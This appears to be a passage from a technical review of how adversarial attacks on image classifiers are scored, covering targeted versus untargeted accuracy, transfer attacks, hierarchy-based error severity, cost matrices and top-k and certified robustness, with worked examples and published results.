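Kannan and colleagues cited the footnote about dog breeds and reported all their ImageNet accuracies under targeted attacks, which they also used to generate the training examples. The attacks in their test suite targeted either a random class or the least likely one, with budgets of up to 16/255, step sizes of up to 2/255 and at most 10 steps. They reported each network's lowest accuracy across these attacks.

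| Training method | Top-1 accuracy under targeted attack |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.7% |
| Best earlier ImageNet defence in the comparison | 1.5% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 3.9% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 27.9% |

Later that year, Engstrom and colleagues attacked the models released with the official code. The released evaluation script ran PGD for 20 steps by default, and raising this to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. They then wrote their own version of PGD and ran it with random target classes until it converged or reached 1,000 steps. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, the classifier labelled 0.6% of images correctly and assigned the target class to 98.6%. An untargeted attack left 0.1% correct. An undefended network did about as badly at that budget.

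The two figures may come from different networks. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result in private correspondence but said that the numbers in their paper came from other models, which they had not released. Their paper describes an Inception v3 network, whereas Engstrom and colleagues attacked a residual network. The 0.6% result therefore shows that the released defence fails, but not how the unreleased models would have fared under 1,000 steps. In any case, ten steps were too few to support the original claim.

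The short search was enough to hide the released network's weakness. Both 27.9% and 0.6% are accuracies under targeted attack, so a change of scoring cannot explain the difference, and a longer search with the same scoring would have exposed the weakness. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found that logit pairing sometimes made it bumpier, with a dip close to the original image. PGD could still get through such a region, but it needed more steps.

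The choice of score made almost no difference here because this network failed by either measure, with an accuracy of 0.6% with random targets and 0.1% without a target. The choice would matter for a defence that partly works, such as one that prevents misclassification into distant classes but still allows an attack to change one dog breed into several others.

Engstrom and colleagues objected to the scoring on principle. They wrote that the 2018 advice, given in a footnote, was about evaluating attacks on ImageNet and does not extend to showing that a defence is secure. Athalye is an author of both papers, so he was partly clarifying his own advice.

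They objected to the training for a similar reason. Adversarial training is supposed to find the altered image with the highest loss and teach the network to label it correctly. Kannan and colleagues instead trained on images altered towards a chosen class, which need not have the highest loss. With random targets, an image of a German shepherd would be altered towards "Doberman" about once in 999 draws, even if that is the easiest mistake to cause.

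### When an attack misses its target and still causes an error

Kannan and colleagues reported accuracy under targeted attack, which can differ widely from the targeted success rate. A targeted attack can lower accuracy without making the model predict the target class for any image, partly because of the loss function.

Suppose the attacker aims at "toaster" on the husky photograph from earlier, using the cross-entropy loss. The slope of the loss with respect to each logit is

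∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − yᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of class i, and yᵢ is 1 for the target and 0 for every other class. For "toaster" the slope is about −1, so the attack pushes that logit up. For "Siberian husky" it is 0.62 and for "malamute" 0.38, so the attack pushes both down, but it pushes harder on the husky. The attacker can change only the pixels and cannot set each logit separately. Suppose the budget runs out with these values:

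| Class | Logit before | Logit after |
|---|---|---|
| Siberian husky (true class) | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Malamute | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Toaster (target) | −2.0 | 2.0 |

"Toaster" has gained 4 points but still ranks last. "Husky" has fallen below "malamute", so the classifier now answers "malamute". If a thousand photographs all gave this result, the targeted success rate and the accuracy under targeted attack would both be 0%. The classifier would look completely safe in a paper that reported only the success rate and defenceless in one that reported only the accuracy.

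In the attack by Engstrom and colleagues, by contrast, 0.6% of images kept the correct label and 98.6% got the target label. The two scores agreed because only about 0.8% of images got another wrong label.

### Choosing targets by meaning

The gap between the scores is much wider in *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (Filus and Cruz-Duarte, 2025). Filus and Cruz-Duarte wanted a better way to pick targets than using the least likely class, which varies between images and between networks and can depend on accidents such as a second object in the background. That makes it hard to explain why a class was the target, or to compare two networks on the same test.

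Their alternative picks targets by the meaning of the class names. A language model turns each name, such as "school bus", into a list of numbers called an embedding. The similarity of two classes is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. For each true class, the method stores the most similar and least similar other classes in a table, and uses these same targets for all networks. It predicts that the most similar class is the easiest target and the least similar the hardest, but does not check this by searching over all the classes.

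Filus and Cruz-Duarte compared four sources of class similarity: the language models BERT and TinyLLAMA; CLIP, a model trained on text and images together; and closeness in the WordNet hierarchy. They ran five attacks on three ordinary ImageNet networks, using images from a 2017 adversarial competition. For each combination, they recorded how often the label changed and how often it became the target. (The printed formula for target hits counts misses instead, which is clearly an error given the description and the numbers.) The averages over all 15 combinations of attack and network were as follows.

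| Source of similarity | Target reached, most similar class | Target reached, least similar class |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 55.6% | 43.8% |
| CLIP | 55.3% | 39.2% |
| BERT | 47.7% | 40.7% |
| TinyLLAMA | 45.9% | 39.9% |

CLIP came within half a point of WordNet at finding easy targets and was the best at finding hard ones. Filus and Cruz-Duarte attribute WordNet's weaker result on distant classes to its many ties. A hierarchy gives many unrelated classes the same similarity value, so the choice among them is arbitrary. Using WordNet also requires matching each class to its entry by hand. However, class names alone can be ambiguous. For example, ImageNet has one class for the bird called a crane and another for the machine.

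The averages combine attacks of very different strength. These are the results for one of the networks, ResNet50V2, with targets from CLIP.

| Attack | Label changed, most similar target | Target reached, most similar target | Label changed, least similar target | Target reached, least similar target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 26% | 26% | 1% | 1% |
| Single gradient step | 90% | 12% | 92% | 0% |
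| SPSA (estimates gradients from outputs) | 94% | 23% | 93% | 0% |
| Iterative attack with momentum | 98% | 94% | 98% | 80% |
| PGD | 99% | 99% | 100% | 99% |

When the single-step attack aimed at the least similar class, it changed the label of 92% of images but moved almost none of them to that class. An evaluator who counted only images that received the target label would call the attack a complete failure despite all the other changed labels.

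PGD, a strong white-box attack that uses the network's weights, reached nearly every target, similar or not. On an undefended network, the choice of target hardly matters to such an attack. It matters for weaker attacks, which hit the most similar class much more easily. All three networks in the study were undefended, so the results do not show how much similarity would affect a target's difficulty on an adversarially trained network, where even PGD often fails.

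### Why targeted success falls in transfer attacks

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the altered image on one network, the *surrogate*, and tries it on another, the *victim*, without access to the victim's weights or outputs. Under transfer, the success rate drops much more for targeted attacks than for untargeted ones.

*On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2021) measured how much the success rate of targeted attacks falls when they are transferred to other networks, using a perturbation budget of 16/255 and ten target classes. Targeted PGD on a VGG19 network caused that network to predict the target class for 95.67% of images. On four other ImageNet networks, the same altered images were assigned to the target class only 0.20% to 0.31% of the time. Naseer and colleagues attribute the loss to class boundaries, which differ between networks.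 A targeted example has to land in the region of one particular class, which may be in a slightly different place in the victim network, whereas an untargeted example can land anywhere outside the region of its true class.

The way attackers search adds to the difficulty. *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2020) identified two problems. One follows from the slope pᵢ − yᵢ given above. As the target's probability on the surrogate approaches 1, the slope approaches zero and the gradient carries less information. Attacks with momentum, which add up the directions of past steps, then continue in the same direction. That is fine for an untargeted attack, which only has to get away from the true class, but a targeted attack needs to keep correcting its direction.

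The other problem is that a targeted loss rewards moving closer to the target but not specifically moving away from the true class. The surrogate can assign the target label to an altered image that still lies close to its original class. Li and colleagues observed that the victim model may then give the correct label, so the attack fails on both the targeted and untargeted scores. They proposed a loss whose gradient grows near the target, with an extra term that pushes the image away from its true class. These changes helped only somewhat. In a benchmark from February 2026, their attack produced the target label every time on the surrogate but only 0.8% of the time on a standard vision transformer, which has a different architecture.

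The benchmark in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) also allows a direct comparison of the two scores. It uses 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images, each with a fixed target, and a perturbation budget of 16/255. Four of its attacks have both untargeted and targeted versions. All four used convolutional networks as surrogates, so the benchmark's four vision transformers were unseen victim models. The table averages the published success rates over those four transformers.

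| Attack on several surrogates | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging of the surrogates' outputs | 54.4% | 0.6% |
| SVRE (reduces disagreement between gradients) | 54.2% | 3.9% |
| AdaEA (reweights the surrogates as it runs) | 54.1% | 0.03% |
| MBA (samples many variants of a surrogate) | 71.0% | 40.7% |

The targeted attacks did worse despite running for 300 rounds instead of 10. Transfer to a new network explains only part of the loss, since AdaEA reached its target for only 19.9% of images on ResNet-50, one of its own surrogates, and SVRE for 9.2%. Plain averaging is clearer evidence of the effect of transfer because it reached at least 98.9% of its targets on three of its four surrogates but almost none on the transformers.

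MBA's 40.7% shows that targeted transfer is possible. Some attacks that use a single surrogate do better. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, *Everywhere Attack*, which attacks many regions of the image, averaged 49.1% on the four transformers. L2T, which transforms the image before computing each gradient, averaged 73.7%. The near-zero figures of 2021 are therefore out of date for undefended networks, at least at 16/255.

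L2T rarely reached its target class on four of the five defended networks, with success rates of 0.2% on an adversarially trained network and no more than 2.9% on the other three. On the fifth, it succeeded for 86.8% of images. The benchmark gives figures of 36% to 49% for another attack, OPS, on the four stronger defences. But Wang, Ge and colleagues write that all the attacks in that comparison had limited effect on defences, so the OPS figures may count every error instead of only images classified as the target class.

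The transfer rate on a defended network can be low because the altered image does not carry over from the surrogate, or because the network is hard to push into the target class even for an attacker who knows its weights. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, separate these causes by dividing the transfer success rate by the success rate of a direct attack on the same network. If a transfer attack succeeds on 5% of images and a direct attack on 10%, the result is 50%, meaning the transfer attack succeeds half as often as the direct one.

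Transfer attacks provide another argument for targeted scoring. At the usual transfer budget of 16/255, an untargeted attack may succeed because it damages the image enough to confuse almost any network, rather than because it has found a weakness that the two networks share. General damage is much less likely to produce one particular class, so a targeted hit is better evidence of a shared weakness. This is close to the reasoning about German shepherds and Dobermans, except that the easy successes come from degraded images instead of similar breeds.

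Even so, Wang, Zheng and colleagues use untargeted attacks for their main test, with the budget cut to 4/255, which leaves less room for general damage. They run targeted attacks at 16/255 as an additional check. Targeted attacks at 4/255 proved too strict a test to be useful. Most of the attacks they tried had a targeted transfer success of nearly 0% at that budget, so the score could not be used to compare them.

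## The case for grading errors by how far they fall from the true class

A targeted score counts only the chosen error, so it ignores all others along with confusions between similar breeds. Some researchers prefer to count every error and weight each by its seriousness. Ma and colleagues point out that a self-driving system that mistakes a pedestrian for a car could kill someone, while mistaking a car for a bus is far less dangerous. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, argue that only some misclassifications are worth causing for an attacker. A malware author benefits when a classifier labels a malicious program as harmless, but has little use for the opposite mistake.

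Zhang and Evans also argue that training a network to prevent every misclassification uses up much of its capacity on confusions that don't matter. Achieving this goal would take a perfect classifier, at least under some definitions of robustness.

### Hierarchical adversarial examples

The simplest graded score has only two grades, near misses and far errors. Ma and colleagues sort the classes into superclasses and define a *hierarchical adversarial example* by four conditions:

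1. The classifier labels the original image correctly.
2. A person cannot tell the altered image from the original. In practice, a perturbation budget replaces this condition.
3. The classifier gives the altered image a wrong class.
4. The wrong class is outside the true class's superclass.

The first three conditions define an ordinary adversarial example, and the fourth limits the definition to far errors.

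*Superclass robust accuracy* is the share of all test images that the classifier still puts in the right superclass after an attack:

superclass robust accuracy = (1/N) · (number of images with ŷᵢ ∈ S(yᵢ)),

where N is the number of test images, yᵢ is the true class of image i, ŷᵢ is its label after the attack, and S(yᵢ) is the superclass of yᵢ. A husky labelled "malamute" counts as correct. On the same altered images, this score is never lower than robust accuracy, because the true class is always in the true superclass. However, an untargeted attack may stop at a near miss when a far error was also reachable, so Ma and colleagues designed an attack that aims only at far errors.

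In another version of the test, the model predicts the superclass directly. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, use CLIP, which labels an image by comparing it with a short text for each class. The text can name a superclass, such as "equine", instead of a class, such as "zebra". They attacked three versions of CLIP that other researchers had trained to resist attacks on the ordinary classes, and found that all three had poor robust accuracy on superclasses one level up. Because the superclass has its own text, a model can be right about "zebra" and wrong about "equine". This is impossible under the formula above, so the two kinds of superclass score are not directly comparable.

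### Distance in the class tree

For a photograph of a dog, superclass robust accuracy treats "cat" and "truck" as equally wrong. Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *Making Better Mistakes*, use a finer measure that dates back to the creation of ImageNet. They find the *lowest common ancestor* (LCA) of the true and predicted classes, which is the smallest group in the class tree that contains both. The severity of the error is the height of that group, meaning the number of steps from it down to its furthest class:

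d(y, ŷ) = height of LCA(y, ŷ).

A correct label has a distance of 0.

In a small example tree, huskies and malamutes are dogs, dogs and cats are animals, and animals and trucks are objects. The group heights are 1 for "dog", 2 for "animal" and 3 for "object". Suppose an attacker alters 100 husky photographs, and two models label them as follows.

| Label after the attack | Distance | Model A | Model B |
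|---|---|---|---|
| Husky (correct) | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Malamute | 1 | 30 | 5 |
| Cat | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Truck | 3 | 2 | 25 |

Both models have a robust accuracy of 60%, but model A has a superclass robust accuracy of 90% and model B only 65%. *Average mistake severity* is the mean distance over the M misclassified images:

average mistake severity = (1/M) · Σ d(yᵢ, ŷᵢ).

For model A this is (30 × 1 + 8 × 2 + 2 × 3)/40, or 1.30, and for model B it is 100/40, or 2.50. Bertinetto and colleagues used the measure on unaltered images, but the formula is the same for attacked ones.

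The distances are only a rough scale. Bertinetto and colleagues say they should be read as logarithms, because the number of classes in a group grows exponentially with its height. Averaging them still treats one husky labelled "truck" as exactly as bad as three labelled "malamute", though nothing about the classes justifies that ratio.

### Why an average over errors misleads

Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021) showed in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* that average mistake severity can improve when a model gets worse. Suppose model B makes all the same errors as before but also labels 25 more huskies as malamutes. Its robust accuracy falls from 60% to 35%, but its average mistake severity also falls, from 2.50 to 125/65, or 1.92. Adding errors lowers the average whenever the new errors are milder than the existing average. The near-miss share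 has the same weakness because it is also calculated only over errors.

This happens with real networks too. Bertinetto and colleagues compared ordinary training with several methods that use the class tree, including one by Barz and Denzler. They tested on unaltered images from a 608-class subset of ImageNet, with a tree of height 13, and from iNaturalist, which has 1,010 classes of living things.

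| Benchmark | Training method | Error rate | Average mistake severity | Average distance over all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet subset | Ordinary | 31.58% | 6.97 | 2.20 |
| ImageNet subset | Barz and Denzler | 41.53% | 6.69 | 2.78 |
| iNaturalist | Ordinary | 44.04% | 2.43 | 1.07 |
| iNaturalist | Barz and Denzler | 60.11% | 2.11 | 1.27 |

By average mistake severity, Barz and Denzler's method is better on both benchmarks. By the last column, it is worse on both.

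Karthik and colleagues recommend the measure in the last column, which averages over all N images and counts correct ones as 0:

average distance = (1/N) · Σ d(yᵢ, ŷᵢ) = error rate × average mistake severity.

The 25 extra errors raise model B's average distance from 1.00 to 1.25, as they should. Karthik and colleagues also examined the two training methods that Bertinetto and colleagues had proposed. At settings that gave low average severity, these methods produced about as many severe errors as ordinary training, plus many more mild ones. Under the corrected measure, none of the earlier methods they tested clearly beat ordinary training. The original results do include a small real gain on iNaturalist, where one method lowered the average distance from 1.07 to 1.03 with almost no change in the error rate.

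Averaging over all images also has a drawback, because the result mostly follows the error rate. Bertinetto and colleagues recount that ImageNet's organisers stopped using a hierarchical error measure in 2012 because it ranked competition entries in the same order as plain error rates. *Hier-COS* (2025) criticises the average for favouring accuracy without adequately capturing severity. For example, a model that labels 10 of 100 huskies as trucks has an average distance of 0.30, while one that labels 40 of them as malamutes has 0.40. The first model scores better even though its errors are farther from the true class. Publishing the number of errors at each distance, as in the table for models A and B, avoids this problem.

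*Hier-COS* also objects that average distances depend on the shape of the tree. Splitting the husky class into two kinds of husky would raise the height of every group above it by one. The distance between cat and truck would then be 4 instead of 3, although neither class had changed. The paper instead proposes a metric based on an order of preference among the classes.

### Scoring by meaning on a commercial classifier

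Commercial classifiers often use labels that don't match ImageNet's, so an evaluator cannot always check for the exact class. Zhao, Dang and Larson (2022), in *The Importance of Image Interpretation*, faced this problem with Google Cloud Vision, whose full list of labels they did not have. The service might label a photograph of a basenji, a breed of dog, as "dog". The usual scoring would count this as a misclassification, although the answer is true.

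They instead counted an attack as successful only if the service's answer was unrelated in meaning to the true class. They took 400 ImageNet-compatible images, each with a random target class, and computed targeted perturbations of up to 16/255 on four ImageNet networks. They uploaded the original and altered images to two of Google's services, which returned up to ten labels per image. A human judge compared the labels with the true class and the target. The attack caused a semantic misclassification if no label was related to the true class, and it reached its target if at least one label was related to the target.

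The study compared three loss functions. The table gives the results for unaltered images and for the most successful loss, which simply raises the target's logit.

| Service | Images | No label related to the true class | At least one label related to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection | unaltered | 31.50% | 0% |
| Object detection | attacked | 62.50% | 19.25% |
| Label detection | unaltered | 9.75% | 0% |
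| Label detection | attacked | 35.00% | 6.25% |

Some of the apparent success has nothing to do with the attack, because object detection already failed on 31.5% of the unaltered images. If those images also failed after the attack, the attack fooled object detection on about 45% of the rest. The corresponding figure for label detection is 28%. A score based on meaning therefore still needs a baseline without an attack.

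The same attack also reduced the number of different labels that object detection returned, from 161 to 83, and animals became more common among them. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the services' training data or design might explain such shifts.

These figures describe Google's services in 2022 and rest on one person's judgement. Zhao and colleagues call for more judges and for checks on how far they agree. Some of their examples show why judges might disagree. An altered photograph of an espresso received labels such as "tableware" but none related to coffee, which counts as a success only if the coffee, rather than the cup, is what matters in the picture. An attack that changes "bedroom" to "living room" produces a wrong label but doesn't help someone who wants to hide that the photograph shows the inside of their home.

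### What counts as similar

Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, ask whether a misclassification into a very similar class should count as a successful attack and, if not, how to measure similarity. They use groups from the WordNet hierarchy, but say the answer may depend on the purpose of the evaluation.

Two reasons to discount a near miss are that it is easy to cause, and so is weak evidence of an attack's strength, and that it does little harm. The first reason, which was the argument about German shepherds and Dobermans, requires a measure of how similar two classes look to a classifier. The second requires a measure of consequences. WordNet arranges nouns by meaning, so it measures neither directly.

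Classes that look alike are usually close in meaning, but not always. ImageNet has a class for the komondor, a dog with a long white corded coat, and another for mops. WordNet puts the two far apart, but a classifier might easily confuse them. *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (2020) reports similar cases from attacks on the GoogLeNet network, using 800 images from 117 dog categories. Even with DeepFool, the attack that caused the least confusion in meaning, some images ended up in classes with a very different meaning because the two classes shared visual patterns. Such cases were not very common.

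Bertinetto and colleagues also tested how far existing trees reflect appearance. They shuffled the tree at random and trained networks to make errors that were mild according to the shuffled version. Measured on the shuffled tree, mistakes were much more severe on average than with the real tree. This suggests that networks more easily keep their errors within groups that look alike, and that the real trees capture much of this likeness. The results hardly changed when they replaced LCA height with another established distance between classes.

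Researchers can also measure visual similarity with a network. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) averages a ResNet-50's internal features over each class's images, then takes the Euclidean distance between the averages. This would probably put komondors closer to mops than WordNet does. But grading errors by this distance is partly circular, because classes that a network often confuses tend to have similar features. The network's most likely errors would then count as mild. The distances would also change with the choice of network.

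Embeddings of class names avoid this circularity because they come from text, but they handle ambiguous names poorly, as with the two kinds of crane. Dong and colleagues used ChatGPT to write superclasses for datasets that had none, then checked them by hand. They note that the same classes can be arranged into different trees, and they train on several trees at once. That may help a model learn, but an evaluator who wants a single score still has to choose a tree.

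*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) builds the grading into the perturbation budget instead of the score. Its measure of how threatening a change is takes into account the WordNet distance between classes, so moving an English foxhound towards "fire truck" gets a lower threat value than moving it towards "Irish wolfhound". The same threat limit therefore permits a larger change towards "fire truck", and a classifier that confuses foxhounds with fire trucks should get a lower robust accuracy than one that confuses the two hounds. This method also relies on WordNet to decide which errors matter.

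### Similar classes with different consequences

Two speed-limit signs are similar in meaning and appearance, but a car that reads a 30 sign as 80 may kill someone. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025), a study of attacks that use misleading text, counts every misclassification for this reason. Its example of a harmful error is mistaking one road sign for another, although its experiments use ImageNet classes.

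Mushrooms are an even harder case for tree distance. ImageNet has separate classes for hen-of-the-woods, which is edible, and gyromitra, which can be deadly. Both are fungi, so in any ordinary tree, labelling a gyromitra as hen-of-the-woods is a smaller error than labelling it as a truck, even though the first error is more dangerous because it could lead someone to eat the mushroom.

Ma and colleagues allow for this kind of problem by letting users build their own hierarchy. A mushroom app could put edible and poisonous species in separate superclasses, so that confusing them would count as a far error. But distance in a tree is the same in both directions, while the harm often depends on which class is mistaken for the other. Calling a poisonous mushroom edible can kill someone, which is far worse than the meal wasted by the opposite error.

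#### Cost matrices

A *cost matrix* removes this restriction. It has an entry C(y, t) for the harm done when the classifier labels an image of class y as class t. The expected cost after an attack is

expected cost = (1/N) · Σ C(yᵢ, ŷᵢ),

with a cost of 0 for correct labels. Several earlier scores are special cases. If every error costs 1, the expected cost is one minus robust accuracy. If only far errors cost 1, it is one minus superclass robust accuracy. If the costs are tree distances, it is the average distance over all images. For the mushroom app, C(gyromitra, hen-of-the-woods) could be 100, the reverse error 1, and "truck" 0.

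Zhang and Evans define a stricter measure, *robust cost*. Instead of attacking the images, they try to prove for each costly class t that no change within the budget can produce it. If the proof fails, they add the cost:

robust cost = (1/N′) · Σᵢ Σₜ C(yᵢ, t) · uᵢₜ,

where uᵢₜ is 1 if they cannot rule out class t for image i and 0 if they can, and N′ is the number of images from classes with at least one costly error. A failed proof doesn't mean that an attack exists, so robust cost can overstate the danger, whereas a score based on attacks can understate it.

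Adding up the costs of all possible targets also exaggerates the harm, because an altered image gets only one label at a time. Suppose an attacker can push one image into any of ten classes that cost 1 each, and another into a single class that costs 9. Their robust costs are 10 and 9, but the attacker can do nine times as much harm with the second image. The highest cost among an image's reachable classes measures the worst harm an attacker can do with it.

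Zhang and Evans also train networks to reduce robust cost. One of their examples is loosely based on a forger who alters the digits on a cheque. Only changes to a larger digit are penalised, and the penalty is the square of the difference, so turning a 1 into a 9 has a penalty of 64 and turning a 4 into a 5 has a penalty of 1. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, training against all errors equally gave a robust cost of 2.245, and their method reduced it to 0.947. The error rate on unaltered digits rose only from 3.39% to 3.47%. In a CIFAR-10 test, the penalty for mistaking a vehicle for an animal was ten times the penalty for mistaking it for another vehicle, and robust cost fell from 4.183 to 3.095 at a budget of 2/255. At the time, only small networks could be tested this way.

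#### Certifying larger networks

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, which appeared at a leading conference in 2025, extend the idea to larger networks and medical images. *Randomized smoothing* adds random noise to an image many times and takes the class that the network gives most often. If that class has probability p₁ and the runner-up has p₂, no change with an L2 distance smaller than

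r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

can alter the answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. Xin and colleagues replace p₂ with the highest probability among the costly classes only.

Suppose that under noise with σ = 0.5, a network labels a husky photograph "husky" 70% of the time, "malamute" 25%, "cat" 4% and "truck" 1%. If every error matters, the guaranteed distance is 0.30. It rises to 0.57 if only "cat" and "truck" matter, and to 0.71 if only "truck" does. The same network gets a stronger guarantee when fewer errors count. (In practice, researchers estimate these probabilities from samples, so they use cautious bounds and the guarantee holds with high probability.)

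#### Who sets the costs?

Cost matrices are hard to fill in. ImageNet has 999,000 possible pairs of true and wrong classes. Zhang and Evans acknowledge that even MNIST and CIFAR-10 have no obvious costs that correspond to real security applications, so they made up representative ones. The people who build a public benchmark cannot set sensible costs the way the owner of a mushroom app can.

Ordinary robust accuracy is still useful when the costs are unknown, because if every cost is between 0 and 1, the expected cost is at most one minus the true robust accuracy. This limit can be very loose. In the example, if only "truck" has a cost, and that cost is 1, model A's expected cost is 0.02, but the limit would be 0.40 even if 60% were its true robust accuracy.

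Benchmark maintainers could instead publish how often each true class was misclassified as each wrong class, and let users decide how much weight to give each error. However, those counts would depend on the attack. An untargeted attack on the gyromitra might stop at a harmless label even if the model could also have been made to predict "hen-of-the-woods", and the mushroom app would look safer than it is.

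## Measures based on the top k predictions

Superclasses, class trees and cost matrices all need someone to decide which classes are alike or which errors matter. Some researchers instead use the classifier's own ranking of the classes for each image. They look at the *top k*, the k classes with the highest scores. Top-5 accuracy, a common measure for ImageNet classifiers on unaltered images, counts an answer as correct if the true class is in the top five.

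### Two measures with one name

In adversarial evaluation, "top-k" can refer to two measures. *Top-k robust accuracy* is the share of all test images whose true class is still among the model's k highest-scoring classes after the attack. The *runner-up share* (not a standard name) is the share of successful attacks whose new label was already among the k highest-scoring classes for the unaltered image. Ozbulak and colleagues used a measure of this kind and found that 71.1% of transferred attacks produced a label from the original image's five highest-scoring classes.

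The two measures can give conflicting results for the same attack. Here are the logits for a husky photograph before and after two hypothetical attacks, with k = 3.

| Class | Unaltered | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siberian husky (true class) | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Malamute | 4.5 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Wolf | 3.0 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| Dogsled | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Toaster | −2.0 | −1.0 | 5.0 |

Attack A changes the label to "malamute", which ranked second on the unaltered image, so the error counts as mild under the runner-up share. But the correct label, "husky", has dropped to fourth, so the image counts as wrong under top-3 robust accuracy. Attack B changes the label to "toaster", which ranked last on the unaltered image, but "husky" is still second, so the image counts as correct under top-3 robust accuracy.

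### Pushing the true class out of the top k

To remove the true class from the top k, an attacker has to lift k wrong classes above it in the same altered image. The attack succeeds when

z₍ₖ₎ − zᵧ > 0,

where zᵧ is the true class's logit and z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th highest logit among the wrong classes. With k = 1 this is the margin loss from earlier. Reza, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *GSBA^K*, use the same difference, computed on probabilities, to guide an attacker who sees only the classifier's outputs.

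Having k reachable classes does not guarantee that this attack succeeds. One change might make the classifier predict "malamute" and another might make it predict "wolf", while no single change ranks both above "husky". The attack can also succeed with fewer than k reachable classes. In attack A, "dogsled" helps push "husky" out of the top three without ever becoming the predicted label.

Testing with an ordinary attack can therefore badly overstate top-k robustness. *Learning Ordered Top-k Adversarial Attacks via Adversarial Distillation* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) reports where the true class ranked after attacks on an undefended ResNet-50. With a long search, the Carlini–Wagner attack made its target class the top prediction on every image, but the true class stayed in the top five 87.0% of the time and had an average rank of 2.6. The attack's loss falls to zero once the target leads, so nothing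 pushes the true class further down. Ten rounds of PGD left the true class in the top five on only 6.7% of images, but changed the images much more. Based on the Carlini–Wagner result alone, the network's top-5 robust accuracy would be 87%, although attacks designed for the top five defeat the network completely.

### Ordered top-k attacks

Zhang and Wu designed attacks that force a whole list of labels. The attacker picks k wrong classes, t₁ to tₖ, and looks for the smallest change that puts t₁ first, t₂ second and so on. One version extends the Carlini–Wagner loss:

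L = Σᵢ max(0, maxⱼ∉Tᵢ zⱼ − minⱼ∈Tᵢ zⱼ), with Tᵢ = {t₁, …, tᵢ}.

The loss is a sum of k terms. The i-th term is positive if any class outside the first i targets outscores one of them. If the target list is "wolf, malamute", the loss on the unaltered husky photograph is 2.0 + 2.0 = 4.0. On attack A's scores it is 0.2, because both targets outscore every other class but malamute outscores wolf.

Their other version, *adversarial distillation*, specifies a logit for every class. The first target gets 10, the second 9.7, and so on in steps of 0.3. All other classes get much lower logits, though those whose names are close in meaning to the targets get slightly higher ones than the rest. The attack then alters the image to bring the network's probabilities as close as possible to the ones these logits imply.

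Zhang and Wu tested both versions on 1,000 ImageNet validation images that three undefended networks all labelled correctly. Each search tried nine settings of the trade-off between succeeding and keeping the change small. The short search ran 30 steps per setting, and the long one ran 1,000. The table shows success rates on ResNet-50 with randomly chosen lists.

| k | Extended Carlini–Wagner, short | Distillation, short | Extended Carlini–Wagner, long | Distillation, long | Average L2 change (distillation, long) |
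|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 0.47 |
| 2 | 99.4% | 99.5% | 100% | 100% | 0.70 |
| 5 | 29.3% | 80.7% | 100% | 100% | 1.35 |
| 10 | 0% | 0.2% | 64.5% | 98.4% | 3.45 |

At k = 10, the long distillation attack succeeded on 94.3% of images even with the hardest list, compared with 20.4% for the extended Carlini–Wagner attack. This must be the hardest list in a sample, because there are about 10³⁰ ordered lists of ten wrong classes. Both attacks largely failed at k = 20 and above.

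None of these attacks had a fixed limit on the size of the change, so they could change the image more when the list of targets was longer. Under the long distillation attack, the largest change to any colour value averaged about 6/255 for one target, 11/255 for five and 21/255 for ten. The success rates for long lists would probably be lower under the usual limits of 8/255 or 16/255, although an attack that minimised the L∞ distance directly might need smaller changes.

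The same experiments give some support to using the runner-up share to measure how easy an error is to cause. With the short search and k = 5, distillation succeeded on 99.9% of images when the targets were the five wrong classes ranked highest on the unaltered image, and on 68.6% when they were the five ranked lowest. Choosing targets by the meaning of their names produced a smaller gap, with success rates of 96.5% for the most similar names and 77.1% for the least similar.

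### Certified top-k robustness

An attack can only show that the true class leaves the top k. Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that it stays there. Like Xin and colleagues, they use randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the image, but their classifier returns the k classes with the most votes. A class l is then certain to stay in the top k under any change with an L2 distance below R, the *certified radius*, which solves

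Φ(Φ⁻¹(pₗ) − R/σ) = minₜ Φ(Φ⁻¹(sₜ) + R/σ) / t.

Here pₗ is the probability that a noisy copy gets label l, and σ and Φ are defined as before. For each t from 1 to k, sₜ is the combined probability of the t least probable of the k most probable rival labels.

The left side is the lowest vote share to which a change of size R can push class l. The term Φ(Φ⁻¹(sₜ) + R/σ) on the right is the highest combined share that those t rivals can reach. Class l drops out of the top k only if all k rivals overtake it, including the weakest of the t, whose share cannot exceed the group's average. Class l therefore stays in the top k if its lowest share is above that average for at least one t.

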